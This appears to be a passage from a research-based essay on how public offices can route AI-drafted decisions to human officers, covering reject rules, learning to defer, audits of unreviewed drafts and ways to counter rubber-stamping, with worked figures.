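| Unflagged drafts | 900 | 10 | 1,800 minutes |

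Two models with the same 5% error rate could therefore be very different to supervise. Wharton draws a similar lesson from Bastani and Cachon's research, which favours AI that is predictably weak at some tasks over AI that is equally reliable at everything. This objection is partly right. A higher accuracy score would not stop rubber-stamping, but a model that could identify the cases it was likely to get wrong might reduce it, and a benchmark could measure that ability before any officer saw a draft.

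Officers would still have to respond to the flags. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. People who saw its suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones. So sending people the doubtful cases is not enough if they also see the model's answer. Flags may also miss omissions, since a model that overlooked a threat in the transcript may still have high confidence in its summary.

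Better information does not always make reviewers more accurate, either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new screen that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An office that evaluated such a screen only by asking officers whether they liked it would miss the lack of improvement in accuracy.

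### How to tell the causes apart

An office that plants errors in drafts can test these explanations by changing one condition at a time. To test workload, it could give a random half of its officers half as many drafts and change nothing else. If this raises the true catch rate from 40% to 60%, about 95 planted errors in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the rise, though the office will need more if each officer sees many of them. If the extra time makes no difference, the office could next try giving officers better access to the sources or more authority to change drafts.

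To find careless officers, the office should compare those who get the same mix of cases and the same time to review them. Some will do worse by luck. If every officer had a 50% chance of catching each seeded error and saw 30 of them, about 19 officers in 20 would catch between 10 and 20. If a few officers fall far below that range while their colleagues do well, that suggests the fault is theirs. If the whole team does badly, replacing the worst few officers won't solve the problem.

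| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Most officers catch more errors when they get more time, better access to sources or lower targets | Catch rates stay the same under much better conditions |
| Officer | A few officers miss far more than colleagues with the same cases and time | The gaps disappear once caseloads are equal |
| Model | Officers catch many more errors when the model reliably flags doubtful drafts | Officers with enough time catch nearly everything without flags |
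| Review is no longer needed | Full checks of a random sample leave no fewer wrong decisions than signing unread | Full checks prevent serious errors at a reasonable cost |

More than one row can apply to the same office. The Home Office's output targets and staff turnover fit the workflow explanation, but without a catch rate, nobody outside the department can tell how much rubber-stamping happens there.

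## How can cases be routed so that officers check the ones that need it?

If officers catch more errors when they have more time per draft, an office that can't hire more officers can have them review fewer drafts. This works only if the office is good at choosing the drafts that need review.

In a hypothetical office, a model writes 1,000 drafts a day, and 50 of them are wrong. Ten officers with seven hours each have 4,200 minutes in total. If they review every draft, each gets 4.2 minutes, and they catch 30% of the errors. If they review only 200 drafts and send out the other 800 unread, each reviewed draft gets 21 minutes, and they catch 80% of the errors in those 200.

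| | Wrong drafts among those reviewed | Errors caught | Wrong decisions issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Review 200, chosen by a rule that captures 70% of errors | 35 | 28 | 22 |
| Review 200, chosen at random | 10 | 8 | 42 |

Reviewing fewer drafts is therefore better with a good rule and worse with a random choice. To find the break-even point, let *q* be the share of all wrong drafts that the rule captures. The two policies catch equally many errors when

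*q* × 80% = 30%, so *q* = 37.5%.

If 200 drafts were picked at random, they would contain 20% of the wrong drafts, so the rule has to do nearly twice as well as chance. The break-even point depends on the catch rates, which the office can measure by planting errors in drafts that officers review at each speed. If officers caught 50% of errors when they spent 4.2 minutes on a draft, the rule would have to capture 62.5% of the wrong drafts.

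These figures assume that officers never spoil a correct draft. If they spoiled 1% at either speed, reviewing everything would add about ten wrong decisions a day and reviewing 200 cases would add about two. Even reviewing 200 cases chosen at random would then do about as well as reviewing everything.

### Ranking the drafts

An office can build a routing rule in four steps.

1. Estimate each draft's chance of containing a material error, using past drafts of the same kind that experts have marked.
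2. Estimate the harm if the error goes out. This is partly a value judgement, so a senior official should set the scale and publish it.
3. Multiply the two, and rank the drafts by the result.
4. Work down the list until the officers have no time left for another proper review.

Suppose a permit renewal has a 20% chance of showing the wrong date, which takes an hour to fix. A benefit refusal has a 3% chance of being wrong, but a mistake would take up 40 hours of the claimant's and the office's time. Multiplying each chance by the hours lost gives expected losses of 0.2 and 1.2 hours, so an officer checks the refusal first. If some files take much longer to review than others, the office can divide each expected loss by the minutes of review the file needs, so that one huge file doesn't displace ten ordinary ones. If officers are much better at catching some kinds of error than others, the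 office should also multiply by the share of such errors they catch.

Drafts usually arrive throughout the day, so the office can't always sort them all before choosing which to check. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best rule for a model that can either answer a question or pass it to a queue of experts. The model passes on a question when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of review. The cost of review includes the delay that one more case causes for the rest of the queue, so the cut-off changes with the backlog.

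That makes sense for customer support, but in a benefits office it could mean that a refusal gets a full review on a quiet Tuesday and none on a busy Friday. The office would struggle to defend this to the person refused. It could instead keep the cut-off fixed and hold the extra cases until the next day, which treats people more equally but makes them wait.

### The reject option and learning to defer

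Computer scientists call a model's ability to decline to answer a reject option. Let η(*x*) be the probability that the model's preferred answer to case *x* is right, and let *r* be the cost of passing the case to a person, as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. The classic formula, known as Chow's rule after a paper of 1970, is

answer if η(*x*) > 1 − *r*; otherwise pass the case on.

With *r* = 0.2, the model answers only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that all that matters is which side of the cut-off this probability falls on. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the penalty for not answering can also vary from case to case. If a review takes 20 minutes and a wrong refusal loses 40 hours, *r* is 20/2,400, and the model would have to be more than 99.2% likely to be right.

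Chow's rule treats the person as equally reliable on every case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped that assumption and called their approach "learning to defer". In their example, a model is bad at detecting melanoma that lacks pigment, but the doctor is even worse. Passing those cases to the doctor would increase errors, however low the model's confidence.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the best rule when every mistake costs the same:

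defer if η(*x*) ≤ P(the expert is right | *x*).

They also subtract a review cost, *r*(*x*), from the right-hand side. Suppose *r* is 0.02. If the model is 85% likely to be right about a type of case and officers are 90% likely, the case goes to an officer, because 0.85 is below 0.88. If the model is 75% likely to be right and officers only 70%, the case stays with the model, even though the model is less likely to be right than in the first example.

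A public authority shouldn't follow that last result mechanically. If the model and the officers are both wrong at least a quarter of the time, the claimant needs a specialist. The formula still helps identify these cases, which a rule based only on the model's confidence would send to officers who can't help.

Both formulas also assume that the expert decides the case afresh. An officer who reviews a draft may be swayed by it, so the office should use the catch rate *c* and the spoil rate *s*. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, review removes more errors than it adds only when a draft's probability of being wrong, *p*, satisfies

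*p* > *s* / (*c* + *s*).

If officers catch 80% of errors and spoil 1% of correct drafts, the cut-off is an error risk of about 1.2%. Reviewing drafts with a lower risk would do more harm than good, even if officers had time to spare.

The practical difficulty is estimating *p*. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are only estimates, as they are in practice. Cho and Sun (2026) propose a way to address this in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*. They studied a system in which one model answers questions about financial reports and another scores the answers. Simple rules that released answers with consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% error limit or released at most 1.3% of answers. They also prove that requiring a higher score doesn't guarantee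 fewer errors among the released answers.

Their method has experts mark a sample of the answers that each possible cut-off would release, and keeps only the cut-offs that pass a statistical test. As the experts marked more answers, the share that the system could release without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, with an error rate of about 1.2%. An office can use the same logic. If it audits 59 randomly chosen drafts that a cut-off would let through and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate among such drafts is below 5%. It needs to audit more drafts if it tries several cut-offs and picks the best.

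No formula can replace this testing. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers yes-or-no decisions in which every party gives well-calibrated probabilities. It proves that any rule that really combines their views will in some settings be less accurate than the least accurate party alone.

### Choosing which parts of a case to check

An office can also decide which parts of a case most need an officer's judgement. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, call this dispatching and tested it on peer review. They used 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. Three fairly cheap models scored papers on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. The task was to use the AI's scores and a few human judgements to predict the average score, from 1 to 10, that human reviewers had given.

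The models were poor reviewers on their own. GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 2,166 of 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. Predictions based on its ten aspect scores missed the reviewers' average by about 0.70 points, compared with 0.48 for predictions based on all ten human judgements. Adding three well-chosen human judgements to the AI's scores also reduced the error to 0.48. For all three models, the best simple rule with three aspects came within 0.013 points of full human review.

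That rule ranks each aspect by the product of two quantities:

value of asking = (effect on the outcome)² × (variation in human judgement that the AI's score can't predict).

Human judgement is needed when a model gives nearly every paper the same mark, because the marks don't show which papers are better. If the model simply marks every paper two points too generously, subtracting two points corrects the error without human judgement.

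More obvious rules did badly. Choosing aspects by importance alone was significantly worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 comparisons. Choosing the two aspects on which the AI and reviewers were likely to disagree most was 0.08 to 0.14 points worse than the best rule.

When choosing three aspects per paper, the best rule always picked originality, significance and whether the evidence supports the claims, so a fixed list would have worked just as well. An asylum office might similarly find that officers should always check the same few grounds, which would be easier to explain and audit than a selection that changes with each case.

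The rule never selected ethics, because at most 3.8% of reviews discussed it. A similar rule in an asylum office could leave out torture or a threat to a child if few files mentioned them. Tan and colleagues recommend that the responsible body list such factors in advance and have a person judge them every time. In their data, this took one more human judgement per paper and changed the prediction error by at most 0.0071 points.

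No reviewers took part in the study. A language model extracted the human judgements from old reviews, and the researchers used them to predict the scores in those same reviews, which made the task easier. When they used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores, judgements on three aspects closed 89–95% of the gap between AI scores alone and full information, compared with 94–98% in the original test. The researchers also tested the method against past scores, which may have been wrong or biased. Tan and colleagues don't claim that the method saves hours, since someone still has to read the paper, as an asylum officer would still have to read the transcript.

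### What should trigger a full review?

An office that can't yet estimate probabilities can start with simple triggers. Each one misses a predictable kind of error.

| Trigger | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low model confidence | Drafts on which repeated attempts disagree | Mistakes that the model makes every time |
| Missing evidence | Statements without a source, standard documents absent from the file | Omitted facts that no checklist mentions |
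| Conflict with the file | "400 metres" where the report says 40 | Omissions, and errors already in the file |
| Adverse outcome | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants |
| Unusual case | Files unlike those used to test the model | Errors in ordinary-looking cases |

Saketos and colleagues measure a model's confidence by having it answer the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. But if the model leaves the husband's threat out of all five summaries of an interview, the summaries can agree perfectly despite the omission. Confidence can also be more reliable for some groups than for others. Hendrickx and colleagues describe setting a separate cut-off for each group, which an office might need to do for interviews conducted through an interpreter.

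A general quality score is a poor substitute for checking whether evidence is missing. In *LLMs for Academic Workflows* (2026), experts rated every AI-written literature review good or better, although the reviews omitted influential studies.

A program that checks each sentence of the draft against the file will find the false 400 metres but not the two missing falls. To find omissions, it has to list the material facts in the file and look for each one in the draft. The office should use a different model for this from the one that wrote the draft, and test it on drafts with material facts deliberately removed to measure how many omissions it finds.

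The unusual-case trigger has an advantage over the others because it can work before any model writes a draft. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where similar cases have different right answers, from novelty, where the model's training data contains nothing like the case. A program can test for novelty using only the file, so the officer can decide the case without a draft that might mislead them.

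However, the difficulty of a case may not show in its wording. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), Moon, Tamura and colleagues worked with a Canadian child welfare agency to track families' progress using caseworkers' notes. The language tools could follow routine goals but failed to detect cases that called for discretionary judgement, where staff most wanted help.

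Sending every draft that sets off any trigger to full review will catch more errors, but it can select more drafts than officers can handle. In the invented office, if 40% of drafts are refusals, the adverse-outcome trigger alone selects 400 drafts, and officers have room to fully review only 200. The office still has to rank the selected drafts, for example by how often past drafts with the same triggers were wrong.

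### Why the office must audit the drafts it lets through

Without audits, an office learns about errors only in the drafts that officers review. Saketos and colleagues show how this can lead a system that learns from its own results to overestimate the model's accuracy. If the model happens to get the first few cases at some confidence level right, the system stops sending such cases to experts, so the overestimate is never corrected. Their algorithm guards against this by using a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy until it has enough evidence.

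An office should also fully review a random sample of unescalated drafts, as Tan and colleagues recommend. Suppose an eleventh officer in the invented office audits 20 of the 800 unread drafts each day. After 20 working days, the officer has checked 400 drafts and found 8 wrong. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.0% to 3.9%, which means between 8 and 31 wrong decisions go out unread each day.

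The office can use this to work out whether its routing rule is good enough. Officers find 28 errors a day in the escalated drafts. They catch 80% of errors, so those drafts must contain about 35. The rule therefore captures between 35/(35 + 31) and 35/(35 + 8) of all errors, or roughly 53% to 81%. Even the low end is well above the break-even point of 37.5%. The calculation assumes that the auditor finds every error, so the office should seed some errors in the audits too.

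Appeals can't replace these audits, because they reveal few wrongful grants and miss errors affecting people who don't appeal. The auditor shouldn't know which drafts the rule classified as safe, because an auditor who knows may skim those drafts and miss errors, which would make the classification look correct.

The office should continue the audits after the rule has been shown to work. A new model or a change in who applies can create errors that the old triggers miss, and these errors can go unnoticed longest in drafts that officers never open.

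### Refusals that need a person regardless of rank

A ranking reduces the total harm across many cases, but it doesn't assure a particular claimant that someone looked at their file. The law may also treat a refusal that nobody read as fully automated. Both are good reasons to give every serious refusal a full review and use the ranking only to decide how officers spend their remaining time.

The arithmetic also supports this when wrongful refusals do much more harm than wrongful grants. Suppose a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful grant. With a catch rate of 80% and a spoil rate of 1%, reviewing a draft refusal does more good than harm if its chance of being wrong is above 0.12%. If the two errors were equally bad, that threshold would be 1.2%.

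But reviewing 400 refusals a day for 21 minutes each takes 8,400 minutes, or twenty officers. With only ten, the office could issue 200 refusals a day and let the rest wait, or cut each review to 10.5 minutes and measure how far the catch rate falls. Either way, officers would have no time left to review grants. If a manager promises a full review of every refusal without adding staff or reducing the number of decisions, the rubber-stamping will only shift from some cases to others.

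Wrongly granting an application can do more harm than wrongly refusing one. If an authority wrongly licenses a childminder, for example, the people most at risk are children who aren't party to the case. For that kind of decision, an office might reasonably require a full review of every grant.

### What helps once a case reaches an officer

Routing a case to an officer does little good if the officer approves the draft without reading it. There are several plausible remedies, some with stronger evidence than others.

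One way is to have officers decide before they see the draft. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people first guessed the answers to questions and then saw two AI responses. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both responses. Even people who were highly confident in their first guess kept it only 38.1% of the time. Switching usually helped, since people got just over a third of the questions right alone and 81.7% with the AI. Recording an officer's view first is useful, but the officer may still abandon a correct view after seeing the draft.

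A stronger version is to withhold the AI's answer altogether on escalated cases. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 1,501 people first judged 30 statements each while seeing the AI's estimate that each one was true. From these results, the researchers predicted how accurate several arrangements would be:

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People judge everything without AI | 67.3% |
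| People judge everything and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without AI | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% |

When tested on new participants, the predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the results. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases made no statistically detectable difference. An office with similar results could therefore hide the proposed outcome on escalated cases and get an independent human judgement with almost no loss of accuracy. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure, so hiding a confident proposal might also make officers examine the case more closely. But judging whether a statement is true is much simpler than deciding a claim, so the office should run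 its own comparison.

An officer who forms a first view from an AI summary instead of the file may treat a matching draft as a second opinion, even though the draft was based on the same summary. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines it in settings where people work with AI.

*ReviseMate* (2025) summarises research which found that explaining an AI recommendation made people more likely to accept it and did not substantially reduce over-reliance. Links to sources are more promising than explanations because officers can use them to check a statement, but none of the experiments described here measured their effect on catch rates. Links also don't guarantee accuracy, because the legal research tools that Reynolds discusses drew on real sources and still hallucinated. An office could test links by giving them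 to a random half of its officers and planting some that lead to a real document that doesn't support the linked sentence.

A second reviewer helps less if both officers tend to miss the same kind of error. If each officer independently caught 80% of errors, two would catch 96%. But suppose the 35 wrong drafts among the 200 contain 25 false statements and 10 omissions, and the first officer catches all the false statements but only 3 of the omissions. A second officer with the same weakness would find about two of the remaining seven, bringing the total to 30 out of 35, or 86%. Two full reviews also take twice as long, so the ten officers could cover only 100 drafts. Unless at least 33 of the 35 wrong drafts were in the top 100, they would not catch more errors than by reviewing all 200 once. It would probably be better for the second officer to start from the file and look only for omissions.

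Officers also tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates experts who improve as they warm up and then get worse as cases accumulate. In one example, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% and then falls towards 70%. Routing rules that took fatigue into account did better than rules that assumed constant performance. But the fatigue was built into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how fast real officers tire. An office can find out by comparing catch rates for seeded errors at different times of day. In the simulation, the AI takes over when the person is exhausted, but an office should hold a serious refusal until the next morning instead.

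Finally, rejecting a draft shouldn't take officers more work than accepting it. In the emissions experiment, people objected less often when they had to type a correction, though their overall accuracy didn't fall. An office can make the effort more equal by asking for a reason either way. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) did this in a randomised experiment in which 65 students had to justify briefly every AI writing suggestion they accepted or rejected. In an office with many drafts, officers might soon paste in the same reason each time, so it would make sense to require reasons only for escalated cases.

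Productivity targets can also penalise officers for rejecting drafts. If an officer gets credit only for signed letters, spending 21 minutes checking a bad draft and sending it back earns no credit. The office could count justified rejections as completed cases for a random half of its teams. It would then need to compare those teams with the other half on both the share of bad drafts caught and the number of correct drafts rejected.
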